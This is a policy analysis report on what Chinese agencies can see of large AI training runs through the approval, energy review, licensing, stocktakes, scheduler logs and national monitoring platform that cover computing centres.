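# What the Chinese state can see of large AI training runs through its oversight of computing centres

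## Computing centres, training runs and the agencies that watch them

Companies and laboratories in China train their AI models in data centres that the state approves, licenses, partly subsidises and increasingly monitors. Does the government therefore already know when someone in the country is training a large model? And could the government report this to other countries if an international agreement on such training came into force?

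The second question depends on the first, since a government can declare only what it has found out, though it may well prefer to keep some of that to itself. The answer to the first depends largely on which forms a computing centre fills in, which meter readings it sends, how often it sends them, and which office receives them. Chinese officials have made broad claims about how much of the country's computing power they can see, but these claims mean little without details of what exactly they see.

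### Training compute and capacity

To train a model, a developer feeds it data, mostly text, and adjusts its internal numbers a little after each batch. For a large model, this takes weeks or months on thousands of chips working in sync. One continuous effort of this kind is called a training run. Its size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, written FLOP, and some laws already impose duties based on that number. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires developers to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

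Chinese statistics instead give the capacity of installed machines, which is a rate, measured in PFLOPS (10^15 operations a second) or EFLOPS (10^18). These abbreviations are easily confused with those for training compute, but capacity differs from training compute roughly as a car's top speed differs from the distance on its odometer. The rate also depends on how precisely the machine calculates. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, an Estonian think tank's study of China's data-centre strategy, explains that the 16-bit number format FP16 is faster and less accurate than the 32-bit FP32, and suits AI work. Chinese figures for AI capacity normally use FP16.

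To get from one quantity to the other:

training compute = number of cards × peak rate per card × utilisation × seconds

A card is one AI accelerator chip with its board, and Chinese sources give the size of clusters in cards. Utilisation is the share of the cards' peak rate that a job achieves, which is always well below one because chips wait for data and for each other. If each card has a peak rate of 1 PFLOPS, roughly the FP16 rate of Nvidia's H100, 10,000 cards have a combined capacity of 10 EFLOPS. At 40 per cent utilisation they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 such cards at the same utilisation, the run takes 29 days, or twice as long if the cards are half as fast.

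An inspector who knows only a centre's hardware can use the same formula to calculate the most computation it could have done. Even with every card at full speed, the 10,000-card centre would need about 116 days to perform 10^26 FLOP at FP16, so an official with a correct inventory could rule out an FP16 run of that size in a single quarter. The same limit may not apply to 8-bit training, because many newer cards work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. The official could not tell from the inventory whether the centre had trained anything.

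### Four levels of knowledge

An authority may know any of four things about a computing centre:

1. that the facility exists, where it stands and who owns it;
2. what hardware it holds, meaning the number and type of cards and their combined capacity;
3. how heavily its customers use it;
4. who is running which job.

The following sections use these four levels to assess each channel of oversight. A building permit may reveal only the first. The second requires an inventory or purchase records, and the third requires meters or reports from the operator. An authority would need the rental contract, or the records of the software that assigns cards to jobs, to establish the fourth. To estimate the size of a run, it would need those records for the whole training period.

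Only the fourth level identifies a training run. The third is close enough to be mistaken for it, partly because "utilisation" has more than one meaning in Chinese policy. A three-year action plan for data centres of July 2021, which Hanso summarises, set a target of 60 per cent utilisation for racks, the cabinets that hold servers. That target is about filling data centres, and a full rack can contain idle cards, so the figure cannot be used in the formula above.

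A busy card may be training a model or answering users of a finished one, which engineers call inference. *大咖说丨刘文强：中国算力发展的十大趋势* (王, 刘 and 张, 2026) reports a forecast by Liu Wenqiang, deputy head of the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under the industry ministry. He expects inference to make up 85 per cent of demand for AI computing by 2030, whereas training used to dominate. If he is right, high usage will become increasingly weak evidence of training.

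An authority can also have information at a higher level without having it at the lower ones. An office that subsidises the rental of computing power may see a customer's name and contract without knowing much about the machines. The regulator that receives a finished model before its public launch learns who made it, possibly months after the training run ended.

### The agencies and who answers to whom

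"Beijing" is shorthand for several agencies in different branches of the state. Most answer to the State Council, China's cabinet.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning ministry, has a large say in where major infrastructure goes. At a news conference in June 2026, its spokesperson Li Chao said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the national computing network, while the NDRC worked with other departments on coordination and policy guidance (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*). The NDRC oversees the National Data Administration (NDA), which began work in October 2023. The NDA's remit covers data infrastructure and the sharing and use of data, and it runs a platform for monitoring and dispatching computing power.

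The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecommunications and, through telecoms licences, the firms that operate data centres for others. It has its own platform and a scheme for registering computing resources. Its research academy, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), drafts standards and compiles industry surveys, so much of MIIT's technical knowledge of computing centres probably comes through CAICT. The Ministry of Science and Technology has a smaller role. It funds research and in 2023 launched the National Supercomputing Internet, which links supercomputing centres and offers their capacity to users. Since that year's government reorganisation, it has also served as the working office of a Communist Party commission on science and technology.

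The Cyberspace Administration of China is outside this hierarchy. It is the public name of the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and it reports to the Party leadership. It focuses on what reaches the public, so developers of generative AI services submit their models to it before launch.

A Chinese ministry cannot give orders to another ministry of equal rank, so when two of them disagree about data, the dispute has to go up to the State Council or the Party centre. The state may therefore hold all four kinds of knowledge about a centre without any single office holding all of them. The NDRC's side has the project file, MIIT has the operator's licence, and the Cyberspace Administration has the name of the model.

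The MIIT and the NDRC share at least a headline total for national AI capacity. In April 2026, MIIT vice-minister Zhang Yunming put capacity at the end of March at 1,882 EFLOPS at FP16, according to 中国电子报's *电子信息制造业新产品、新模式、新场景不断涌现* (2026). In June, the NDRC's spokesperson gave the same figure, expressed as 1.882 million PFLOPS. The match doesn't show whether the agencies also share records of individual centres.

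### East Data West Computing

The state's current interest in seeing its computing centres as one system grew out of a programme for deciding where to build them. East Data West Computing (东数西算) sends data from China's crowded east to be processed in the west, where renewable power is plentiful and the air is cooler. Hanso groups it with earlier national schemes that moved water, electricity and gas across the country. The idea appeared at the NDRC in March 2020, and a pilot followed in Gansu province that September. In May 2021 the NDRC explained its plan for a system of national computing hubs, whose stated aims already included scheduling computing power on a large scale.

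The programme formally launched on 17 February 2022, with approval for eight hubs and ten data-centre clusters. China Daily's *National computing network to synergize east and west* (2022) lists the hubs: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area, Chengdu-Chongqing, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. The first four are in or around the rich eastern and south-western conurbations, where the customers are. Each hub set up a leading group for construction, and in several regions, including Guizhou and Gansu, provincial officials head it, so much of the day-to-day knowledge of a project starts at the provincial level. By August 2024 the eight hubs had attracted 43.5 billion yuan in direct investment.

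This infrastructure can run finished models, so using it does not imply training. Hanso gives the examples of a system that checks the hygiene of street vendors selling rice noodles in Changsha, and a DeepSeek model that a city government in Gansu runs for public services.

The programme has since become part of the wider national integrated computing network, which is to link centres across the country so that the state can monitor and allocate their capacity as one system. According to *全国一体化算力网怎么建* (2026), an article in 人民日报, the Party's main newspaper, the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, calls for pressing ahead with East Data West Computing and for building a multi-layered system of computing facilities together with the national network. 鄭's *工信部：有序部署萬卡、十萬卡及以上智算集群 適配國產算力晶片* describes MIIT's plan for the communications industry over the same years, which adds the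 goals of more automated monitoring of computing power, better matching of supply with demand, and a higher rate of use.

The monitoring's purpose shapes what it is likely to collect. An agency that wants to send work to idle machines has to know where the machines are, what they can do and which are free, but it has little need to know what the busy ones are computing. A system built for allocation would therefore probably collect good data on hardware and use but little on jobs, unless somebody added job monitoring for another reason.

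Geographic concentration may help the planners. Liu Wenqiang now describes the layout as "8+10+3", meaning the eight hubs and ten clusters plus three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply. He expects the hubs and zones to carry close to 90 per cent of AI capacity by 2030. This is a conference forecast, however, and even if it is correct, about a tenth of a very large total will be elsewhere.

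### How much there is to watch

The latest official total is 2,592 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of September 2026, up 146 per cent in a year. Xie Cun, who heads MIIT's Information and Communications Administration Bureau, announced it at a State Council Information Office press briefing on 20 October, and it later appeared widely in reports from November conferences. 周 and 赵 (2026) reported it for the state news agency Xinhua in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. In the remarks that IT之家's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座，千兆光网 10G PON 端口达 3340 万个* (2026) took from the official transcript, Xie did not state a precision. Liu specified FP16 a month later.

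This capacity has grown steeply. 人民網日本語版's *2025世界計算大会、世界計算分野イノベーション成果トップ10を発表* (2025) gives a total of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025. An NDA report put the total at 1.59 million PFLOPS (1,590 EFLOPS) at the end of that year, according to the state-run Global Times. From March to September 2026, it rose by 710 EFLOPS.

Other published totals are not comparable with this series. VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc tăng cường tự chủ trong ngành công nghiệp điện toán* quotes the NDA's head, Liu Liehong, as saying in November that China had passed 3.1 million PFLOPS, but he was counting computing power of every kind. 聯合新聞網's *靠智能算力趕超！報告稱大陸算力規模位世界第二 全球佔比兩成* cites an industry report on servers that put all Chinese computing in 2025 at only 962 EFLOPS, well below the NDA's figure for AI capacity alone that year. A difference in numerical precision might explain the gap. 陳's *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍* compares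 the March figure with the total for China's machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers and finds it more than 6,000 times larger. Some experts in the article suspected a hidden pool of computing power. The computer scientist Jack Dongarra offered two other reasons: China no longer submits details of its best machines to the list, and ratings for AI hardware run higher than ratings for general-purpose computing. If two governments exchange totals without first agreeing on the numerical precision and the kinds of machine to count, their totals will not measure the same thing.

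Even a perfect total of national computing capacity would not reveal a training run. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days occupies about 29 EFLOPS, or 1.1 per cent of the September capacity. About 25 times that much capacity had been added over the previous six months.

The count of big clusters is more useful, because the largest runs need many closely connected cards. Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* describes a 10,000-card cluster as a single installation of at least that many accelerators, used for both training and inference of models with trillions of parameters. According to Liu Wenqiang, China had completed 52 facilities above this size by November 2026. The NDA's report counted 42 "large" clusters at the end of 2025. *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second* (2026) describes these as 10,000-card clusters too,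 but it attributes the report to the wrong agency, so the rise from 42 to 52 is plausible but not certain. Either count is small enough for one office to follow each site individually. At 10,000 cards of 1 PFLOPS each, 52 facilities would hold 520 EFLOPS, a fifth of the national total. This is a guide to scale, not an estimate, because many facilities are surely larger than the minimum and some have slower cards.

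Large clusters may be hard to recognise from outside. Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, the first 100,000-card cluster of Chinese design, was completed in July 2026 and fits into 2,000 square metres. Its chief designer says that comparable clusters take up far more room. Floor area is therefore a poor guide to the hardware inside, and an authority has to get the inventory from the operator. MIIT plans more clusters of this size. Liu said that China still has to improve its monitoring and dispatch of computing power, and recommended a proper system for monitoring how much of the installed capacity is used.

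## Approval, licensing and state ownership of computing centres

A company must satisfy several offices before starting up a large computing centre in China. It proposes a site, files the project, submits its energy plans, arranges a power connection and, if it plans to rent out the machines, obtains a telecoms licence. Inspectors check the centre's electricity use while it operates. Officials designed most of this paperwork to prevent waste of money, land and power, so it covers buildings and their energy supply much better than what the machines compute.

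### Site and project file

The proposed site has to fit the hub plan. In MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), six central bodies called for closer monitoring of the share of racks that hold servers, and for a stronger case for new projects wherever that share was below 50 per cent. *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), an action plan on data-centre energy use from the NDRC and other agencies, says that new large centres should go first to the hub clusters. It also says that a city whose data centres have been running for over a year and are less than half full overall should in principle plan no more large ones. To apply this rule, the city has to collect figures on rack occupancy from its existing centres.

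The company behind a privately financed centre must also file project details with the government. Under a 2016 State Council regulation, a company whose project doesn't need formal approval must notify the local authority, usually the development and reform commission, of the project's name, location, scale, content and total cost. The authority therefore learns who owns the centre and where it is, but not necessarily how many AI accelerator cards it has.

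Shanghai requires more detail in project plans. Its industry regulator, the Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, issued construction guidelines for intelligent computing centres with *关于印发《上海市智算中心建设导则（2025年版）》的通知* (2025). Builders must specify the site, scale, function, technical design, energy-using processes and intended users. An official reading the plan may well learn that the centre is meant for training large models. But the plan only records an intention, and the machines may start work a year or two later for a different customer.

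### Energy review

Energy review gives officials their strongest control over a project, because a company may not build or run a centre without passing it. The NDRC's current national measures took effect on 1 September 2025, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025), and the provinces have been writing their own versions. Under Inner Mongolia's *固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025), a government-funded project has to pass before the builder submits its feasibility study, and a private one before construction starts. Shanghai's second draft of its own rules has nearly the same wording. Reviewers assess the project's expected energy use, efficiency and carbon emissions, along with the builder's planned energy-saving measures.

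A project's annual energy use, measured in tonnes of coal equivalent, determines which office reviews the project. The table below gives the thresholds in Zhejiang's draft rules. The two middle columns are conversions that assume each card draws 1.5 kW, including its share of the server, network and cooling, which is about right for an Nvidia H100.

| Annual energy use (tonnes of coal equivalent) | Average load | Approximate number of cards | Reviewing office |
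|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.9 to 4.6 MW | 620 to 3,100 | County |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 4.6 to 9.3 MW | 3,100 to 6,200 | City |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 9.3 to 46 MW | 6,200 to 31,000 | City, on the province's behalf and with a copy to the province |
| 50,000 and above | 46 MW and above | 31,000 and above | Province |
| 500,000 and above, in "key fields" | about 190 MW and above | about 127,000 and above | NDRC |

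The last row uses a different conversion because, for that threshold, the draft uses whichever of two methods gives the higher energy figure. The higher figure comes from counting the coal a power station burns, roughly 0.3 kg per kilowatt-hour, instead of the heat content of the electricity.

A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 29,000 cards of 1 PFLOPS each. A centre of that size would draw some 43 MW, and in Zhejiang a city office would review its energy file. The NDRC would review only clusters well above 100,000 cards, and only if the state counts data centres among the key fields. Other provinces may divide the work differently. The NDRC can presumably ask for any file, but it would not automatically receive the energy file of every centre capable of a very large run.

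The file that a builder submits for review describes the centre as planned. Reviewers have some reason to look at the equipment list, since the 2024 action plan requires new centres to use servers that meet national efficiency standards, but a builder can satisfy the reviewers without saying much about the accelerators. The plan also limits PUE, the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to the electricity that its computing equipment uses. By the end of 2025, new large centres had to reach a PUE of 1.25 or less, and those in the hubs 1.2. Local governments are to speed up the review and guarantee the power supply for intelligent computing centres that belong to the national plan for AI infrastructure. The projects that matter most for large training runs may therefore get the quickest review, although the central government presumably keeps a list of them.

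Owners can later change a computing centre's hardware without constructing a new building. Shaanxi's *固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025) partly addresses this by covering expansions and technical upgrades as well as new construction. A project that consists only of buying equipment counts as started once the equipment is on site and installation begins. A company that fills an existing hall with thousands of new cards may therefore need a new review. A gradual replacement of old cards with faster ones that use the same power would be much easier to miss.

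Officials also check some projects after approving them. In the last quarter of 2025, the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform picked projects at random to see whether they had followed the energy-review rules. On 2 December, its inspectors carried out online checks of the second phase of a computing park in Fangshan and the second phase of a cloud data centre, and found no violations at either. An online check may be enough to compare a centre's approved energy use with its meter readings, but inspectors can't use it to count accelerator cards.

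### Power, licences and meters

The grid company, which in most of China is State Grid, owned by the central government, learns a site's planned load before connecting it and later bills for actual consumption. A new data centre supplied with 15 MW could equally hold a 10,000-card cluster or be a large conventional centre full of web servers. Power records are therefore useful for listing sites to ask about.

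Chen Yili, deputy chief engineer at CAICT, told a conference in June 2025 that MIIT had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). Licensing gives the ministry a register of operators and some leverage over them, because they need the licence to stay in business. But 7,000 is about 135 times the number of 10,000-card facilities that Liu Wenqiang counted in November 2026, so most entries are irrelevant to large training runs. The licence is for firms that sell data-centre services and does not cover a developer that trains models only for its own use in its own building.

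After opening, a centre mostly deals with energy officials. In Shanghai, it may have to connect to the city's online energy platform; a city form for projects that receive energy-saving funds has a field for this. The city also inspects centres annually, and its 2026 notice covers computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks. MIIT counts a standard rack as 2.5 kW, so the threshold is 2 MW, enough for about 1,500 H100-class cards. Operators had until 11 September to check themselves against the efficiency standards and submit stamped reports. The inspection list identifies individual buildings, including two at Tencent's AI computing centre and one at an Alibaba base, so privately owned centres are also subject to inspection.

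An operator that calculates its PUE has to meter its computing equipment separately, and this reading can rule out a large training run. On H100-class cards at 40 per cent utilisation, the computing equipment uses roughly 90 GWh for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If a centre's equipment used only 10 GWh in a year, the run did not take place there that year. A high reading is much weaker evidence that a run did take place, since inference uses electricity too. The figures can also arrive late. Under the *2025年度国家绿色数据中心评价指标体系*, applicants for the national green data centre list submit totals for the whole of 2024, long after a three-month run in the spring of that year would have ended.

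Energy inspectors do have to find out what the machines are computing in one case, because the 2024 action plan tells them to keep up the fight against cryptocurrency mining in data centres. Mining is an offence, whereas the government wants to encourage the training of large models. If it ever wanted to find particular training runs, it would have inspectors with experience of looking for a prohibited use of computing.

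### Shanghai's recommended suppliers

A city can learn much more when companies want something from it. On 31 March 2025, the Shanghai commission invited firms that rent out AI computing power to apply for a list of recommended suppliers. *关于开展2025年度“模塑申城”工程服务商推荐目录申报工作的通知* (2025) requires applicants to hold a data-centre or internet-service licence. Their centres in Shanghai must have a measured PUE of 1.25 or below and a link to the city's energy-monitoring platform. Applicants must also be able to connect to the city's platform for allocating AI computing power. They need at least 1,000 PFLOPS at FP16 in Shanghai or 5,000 PFLOPS across China, some of it on domestically controlled technology.

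The application form has a row for each location, with columns for the card model, the number of cards, their FP16 capacity and the number connected to the city's allocation platform. Shanghai has its own reasons for wanting this hardware inventory. *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027年）* (2025) sets a target of 200 EFLOPS by 2027, with over 70 per cent of it domestically controlled, and officials can't measure that share without knowing whose chips are in the racks.

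Applicants also attach a list of the Shanghai AI developers they serve, giving each customer's name and industry, the period of the project, the capacity supplied and the value of the contract, with a copy of the contract or a letter from the customer as proof. An official can use a single row to estimate roughly how many operations a named developer could have run. Suppose that a supplier rented 5,000 PFLOPS of capacity to a model developer for half a year. At full speed, the cards could have performed 7.9 × 10^25 operations, and at 40 per cent utilisation about 3.2 × 10^25. Both figures are above the level at which the EU requires notification. The row wouldn't show whether the developer used the cards for one training run, for twenty smaller ones or to serve a chatbot.

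This is the closest any of these forms comes to describing a training run, and applying is voluntary. Firms apply because the commission consults the list when it awards subsidies, so they have a motive to highlight large customers and perhaps to exaggerate. They sign a declaration that their figures are true and agree to cooperate with checks. A supplier that doesn't need the city's help can choose not to apply, and so can any company that trains on its own machines.

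### The national review of 2025

In 2025 the central government had to ask what computing centres the country had built, and the NDRC started a nationwide assessment. The Reuters report in Malay Mail described a glut. Local governments had built centres without much regard for demand, and four sources estimated that customers used only 20 to 30 per cent of the capacity. The NDRC also tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects. Reuters based its account of the review on two unnamed sources and a document its reporters had seen, and the NDRC did not comment.

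A public notice from Shanghai, *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), confirms that the central agencies were collecting data on this scale. On 17 April 2025, the city's commission passed on a request from the NDRC, MIIT and the NDA for a national stocktake of computing power, which was probably part of the same review. Telecoms operators, cloud companies and owners of computing facilities had to report data as of midnight on 31 March for every centre they had built, were building or planned to build. The items include investment, operating status, computing capacity, rack occupancy, the number of chips, the share of chips made in China and the design PUE. The notice doesn't list customers or jobs.

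Companies had five days to submit their figures on two stamped paper copies and a USB stick. They took responsibility for the figures and in principle could not correct them afterwards. The commission promised to trace and punish false entries, and forbade anyone to leak or sell the data. A government that can collect all this in under a week has a strong means of finding out about hardware, at least where companies answer honestly.

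The exercise also shows that energy files, project files and licences for thousands of centres had not given the three agencies a usable inventory. MIIT had finished its own count three months earlier. *关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) required Shanghai firms to register every centre of more than 100 standard racks on the ministry's platform by 13 January. MIIT then co-signed the request for a second count, so its register presumably lacked some of what the NDRC wanted, such as centres that existed only on paper.

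According to a person familiar with the review, the NDRC meant to require an agreement with a buyer of the computing power, and a minimum rate of use, before it let a project proceed. Reuters could not get the thresholds. If the rule works as described, planners learn the name of at least one large customer before the builder installs any machines. Reuters also counted more than 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, against 11 in 2023. The review may not explain the increase, because most of that period came before it and local governments were also worried about money.

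### The order on foreign chips

Later that year, officials reportedly issued guidance that new data centres with any state funding may use only Chinese AI chips. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), another Reuters report, attributes this to two sources. Regulators had ordered projects less than 30 per cent complete to remove any foreign chips they had installed, or to cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The sources did not identify the regulators, and it was unclear whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in certain provinces.

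To enforce this, officials have to know whether a project took public money, how far construction has got, and which chips it contains or has on order. The April stocktake covered chip numbers and the domestic share, including at unfinished and planned centres, so the central agencies already had much of this information. Nobody has reported that they used it. They may equally have sent the order to every funded project and relied on the owners to identify themselves.

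The order could affect many data centres. From government tenders, Reuters found that AI data-centre projects had drawn over $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and that most data centres in China had received some. The report gives one specific case, a facility in a north-western province that a private technology company was developing with state money. The company had planned to use Nvidia chips there, but suspended the project before construction began. This is good evidence that the state can stop a project, but it doesn't show how well inspectors can detect chips, because there were none to find. A better test would be a case where cards had to be removed from a half-finished data centre and inspectors had to check that they were gone, but no such case has been made public.

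The order may also make owners less honest in future inventories about their foreign chips, which many developers preferred for training. Declaring Nvidia cards carried no obvious risk in April, but by November a company that did so risked losing them.

### State-run clusters and their job logs

A cluster's operator knows things that no permit contains, such as how many cards a user requested for a job. Users of a shared cluster submit jobs to a program called a scheduler and specify the number of cards they need. The scheduler queues each job, assigns it free cards, starts it and releases the cards when it ends. A draft local standard from the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation defines computing scheduling similarly, as identifying what tasks need and what resources are free, assigning resources to tasks and coordinating the work.

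A computing centre's scheduler normally logs each job, because operators need the records to bill customers and trace faults. An entry typically gives the account, the number of cards, the start and end times and whether the job finished or crashed. If an entry shows 25,000 cards running for 60 days, and each card has a peak speed of 1 PFLOPS, the job cannot have used more than 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, it used about 5.2 × 10^25. An authority with this record would know the user and have a fair estimate of the job's size.

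Operators' job logs can be hard to interpret. Failures are common when a training run uses thousands of cards, so developers save their progress and restart, and one run may appear as dozens of jobs that someone has to piece together. A customer may also rent a large block of cards for months and run its own scheduler inside it, which leaves one long entry in the operator's log. The account may belong to a reseller rather than the developer. The log doesn't have to include a job's purpose, although a single job that holds tens of thousands of cards for weeks is unlikely to be anything but training or a very large scientific calculation.

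At least one public cluster appears to track training jobs separately from other jobs. The Beijing AI Public Computing Platform passed 10,000 PFLOPS in March 2025, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025). The newspaper credits the platform's monitoring system with a completion rate above 99 per cent for training tasks over a year. To calculate that rate honestly, the operator must know which jobs were training tasks and how each one ended.

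The largest state-backed pool of this kind is the science ministry's National Supercomputing Internet. Its core node in Zhengzhou began trial operation in February 2026 and opened officially in July, with more than 100,000 AI cards. ECNS (2026) reported that the whole network then had over 250,000 GPU cards and 3.5 million ordinary processor cores. If those GPU cards averaged 1 PFLOPS each, they would provide about a tenth of the national AI capacity of September 2026, though many are surely slower.

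The Sugon 8000 cluster at Zhengzhou shows why a usage log matters more than a card count. Global Times reports that the cluster's designers built it to switch between high-precision scientific calculation and lower-precision AI work within the same task. Its chief designer says that if it ran only inference, it could meet 5 to 10 per cent of China's current demand for tokens, the units of text that language models process. The operator could probably find out in an afternoon how the cluster was being used, but an outsider who knew only that the cards were busy could not tell these uses apart.

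### From the operator to a ministry

The operator's knowledge is of little use to the state unless it reaches an agency that is looking for training runs. At Zhengzhou the operator is close to such an agency, at least on paper. According to a Global Times report on the launch, the project is to build a national system for coordinating and dispatching computing resources, and the core node's duties include operational management and resource scheduling. Whoever runs the platform probably records the customer, the number of cards and the period for each order that passes through it. Customers who deal directly with a member centre might appear only in that centre's log. Neither account of the launch mentions a duty to send job records to the science ministry, though the ministry could surely get them if it asked.

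The state telecoms companies answer to different offices. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission supervises China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom as their owner, and MIIT regulates them. They also report on their computing each year to a third body, the NDA. Under its *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), a survey that the statistics bureau has approved until January 2028, centrally owned companies submit figures for the previous year by the end of February. Besides answering dozens of questions about data, they give their total computing capacity, the share of AI servers and an estimate for the following year. The survey has no field for customers or computing jobs, and a telecoms company with several large clusters can report a single capacity figure for the whole group.

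The survey collects slightly more information from some other organisations. National laboratories report the capacity they own, the capacity they rent and the number of large models they have built. Technology firms above a certain size, including private ones, also report their capacity and number of general-purpose models. A laboratory that reports two new models and a lot of rented capacity has very likely trained a model. The NDA would learn of this up to 14 months later, without the date or size of any training run. The Statistics Law also forbids officials to use figures that identify a respondent for non-statistical purposes, so a regulator could not lawfully use them to investigate a particular laboratory.

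City governments may have more direct access to the machines than any ministry, since they or their investment companies own many of the public centres. But the largest runs may take place elsewhere. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) finds that some AI centres are used much more heavily than others, and that those led by local governments and state investors in particular have room for improvement. It also says that pre-training a foundation model, the long first phase in which the model learns from most of its data, requires a high-end cluster of 10,000 cards. Centres with a few hundred PFLOPS are enough for smaller models and for adapting existing ones. Beijing would learn less from the full logs of a hundred half-empty municipal centres than from those of one busy cluster in Zhengzhou, and neither would cover the private clusters where developers train on their own machines.

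CAICT's Chen Yili has described a planned national service that would organise and schedule public computing power, largely ending this separation. "Everything will be handed over to our cloud", he said. If the service did schedule the jobs, it would generate a central record of them. Reuters found analysts sceptical of the plan, partly because the centres use a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips that are hard to run as one system.

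Until then, the state's advantage as an owner is that it can demand a scheduler log from a company it controls without needing a new law. The stocktake of April 2025 suggests that the company could respond within days. But an official would have to know which cluster to ask about and roughly when the run took place. The operator would also need to have kept the log, and a company that keeps job records only until its customers have paid might have nothing to hand over a year later.

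## The planning agencies' monitoring and dispatch platform

Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, hosts the screens of the NDA platform, where an official could start looking for which cluster to ask about. It is officially called a "test and verification" platform, and its status is a little uncertain. The NDA's report on 2025 says it was in operation by the end of that year. HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*, which relays a state television report of 9 August 2026, describes it as being in trial operation.

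### Watching machines and placing jobs

The platform has two functions, monitoring and dispatch, which official accounts tend not to distinguish. Monitoring means collecting data on where machines are, how much computing capacity they have and how busy they are. Dispatch means choosing a centre for a customer's job and sending the job there.

Dispatching a computing job requires some information about it. In *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, an article for People's Daily, Wang and Wu (2026) quote Zhang Huawei, the product manager of China Mobile's dispatch platform, as saying that a task's urgency, budget and chip requirements should determine where it runs. Zhang Xianghong, who heads the infrastructure working group of the national data standards committee, TC609, compares the network to a highway where remote surgery gets the emergency lane,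 while large-model training and film rendering can wait in line. To prioritise jobs this way, someone has to specify whether each one is a training job. Dispatch can therefore show who is running what, whereas monitoring shows only how busy the machines are.

But dispatch covers far less capacity. At the end of 2025 the platform could dispatch 110,000 PFLOPS, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), or about 7 per cent of the AI capacity then installed. The whole pool could have held fewer than four 100-day runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, and only if the machines were in the right places. The figure also measures the capacity available for dispatch, and the platform may dispatch much less work than that. The closest figure for actual use is HK01's mention of more than a hundred "application scenarios", a unit that could cover anything from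 a hospital's image reader to a whole industry.

Large developers have little reason to use a dispatcher, because their training runs need closely connected cards. *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026), an article from People's Daily's app, puts the network delay between any province and the eight hubs at under 20 milliseconds. That is short enough for many services, but it can be thousands of times the delay between neighbouring cards in a cluster. A dispatcher could still send an entire run to one centre, but a company that needs 30,000 cards for three months would more likely negotiate a lease with the owner.

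The customers in official accounts are much smaller. According to the app's article, an entrepreneur in Chengdu has halved his costs by renting remote machines through a dispatch terminal. An animation studio in the Greater Bay Area sends its rendering to the Gui'an cluster in Guizhou. These are good uses of idle capacity, but an official would learn nothing about frontier training from the records they generate.

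The NDA's head, Liu Liehong, told a conference session in Fuzhou in April 2026 that computing services were moving from supplying resources to delivering tasks, according to CGTN (2026). If he is right, customers will increasingly describe the work they want done instead of renting a block of cards without saying what it is for. Dispatch records would then be more informative, at least for the customers who use dispatch.

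### From a computing centre to the screen in Shenzhen

A centre usually joins the system through a local platform. Shanghai's data bureau and its communications administration invited companies to apply by 15 June 2026 to become "computing ecosystem partners" of two such platforms. Their notice, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*, requires companies that want to supply computing power to promise to connect to the platforms, report data such as the type and scale of their resources, and provide a stable service to users in the city. The arrangement normally lasts at least a year. Xiamen's more technical interface document of November 2025 provides for daily reporting of basic and business indicators to the municipal dispatch platform.

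The next stage is a platform for a hub or province. Inner Mongolia has one in the Horinger data-centre cluster near Hohhot, where staff monitor machines belonging to several cloud services and allocate work among them. 黃 reported for the Hong Kong financial news service 經濟通 that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang visited the region's platform in May 2026 and called for connecting more computing power and matching it better with demand.

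The local platforms then pass data up to the national one. This requires a shared format, which TC609 has been writing. Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on seven technical documents* (2025) records that the committee sought comments on seven drafts between 7 June and 6 July 2025. Their subjects included monitoring interfaces, resource management and scheduling, and how to measure computing power. Wang and Wu report that the committee had released nine technical documents by June 2026.

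The plans for the national platform itself may have been less settled. In April 2026 a business federation in Guangxi prepared a discussion draft of its own standard for monitoring platforms. Its reference list includes a construction guide for the national monitoring and dispatch platform, marked as a draft. The Guangxi document is rough (the English title on its cover belongs to a standard on clinical examinations), so it is weak evidence of whether the guide was still a draft. But it suggests that people were building local platforms before they had a final version of the guide.

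Wang and Wu describe screens in Shenzhen that show real-time data on computing resources across the country. Deng Qing, who directs the laboratory's work on the computing network's ecosystem, told them that the system gives a clear picture of AI capacity and its distribution between regions. He also said that effective scheduling requires real-time data on distribution, workload and utilisation, but officials have not said that every centre connected to this platform already sends its workload data.

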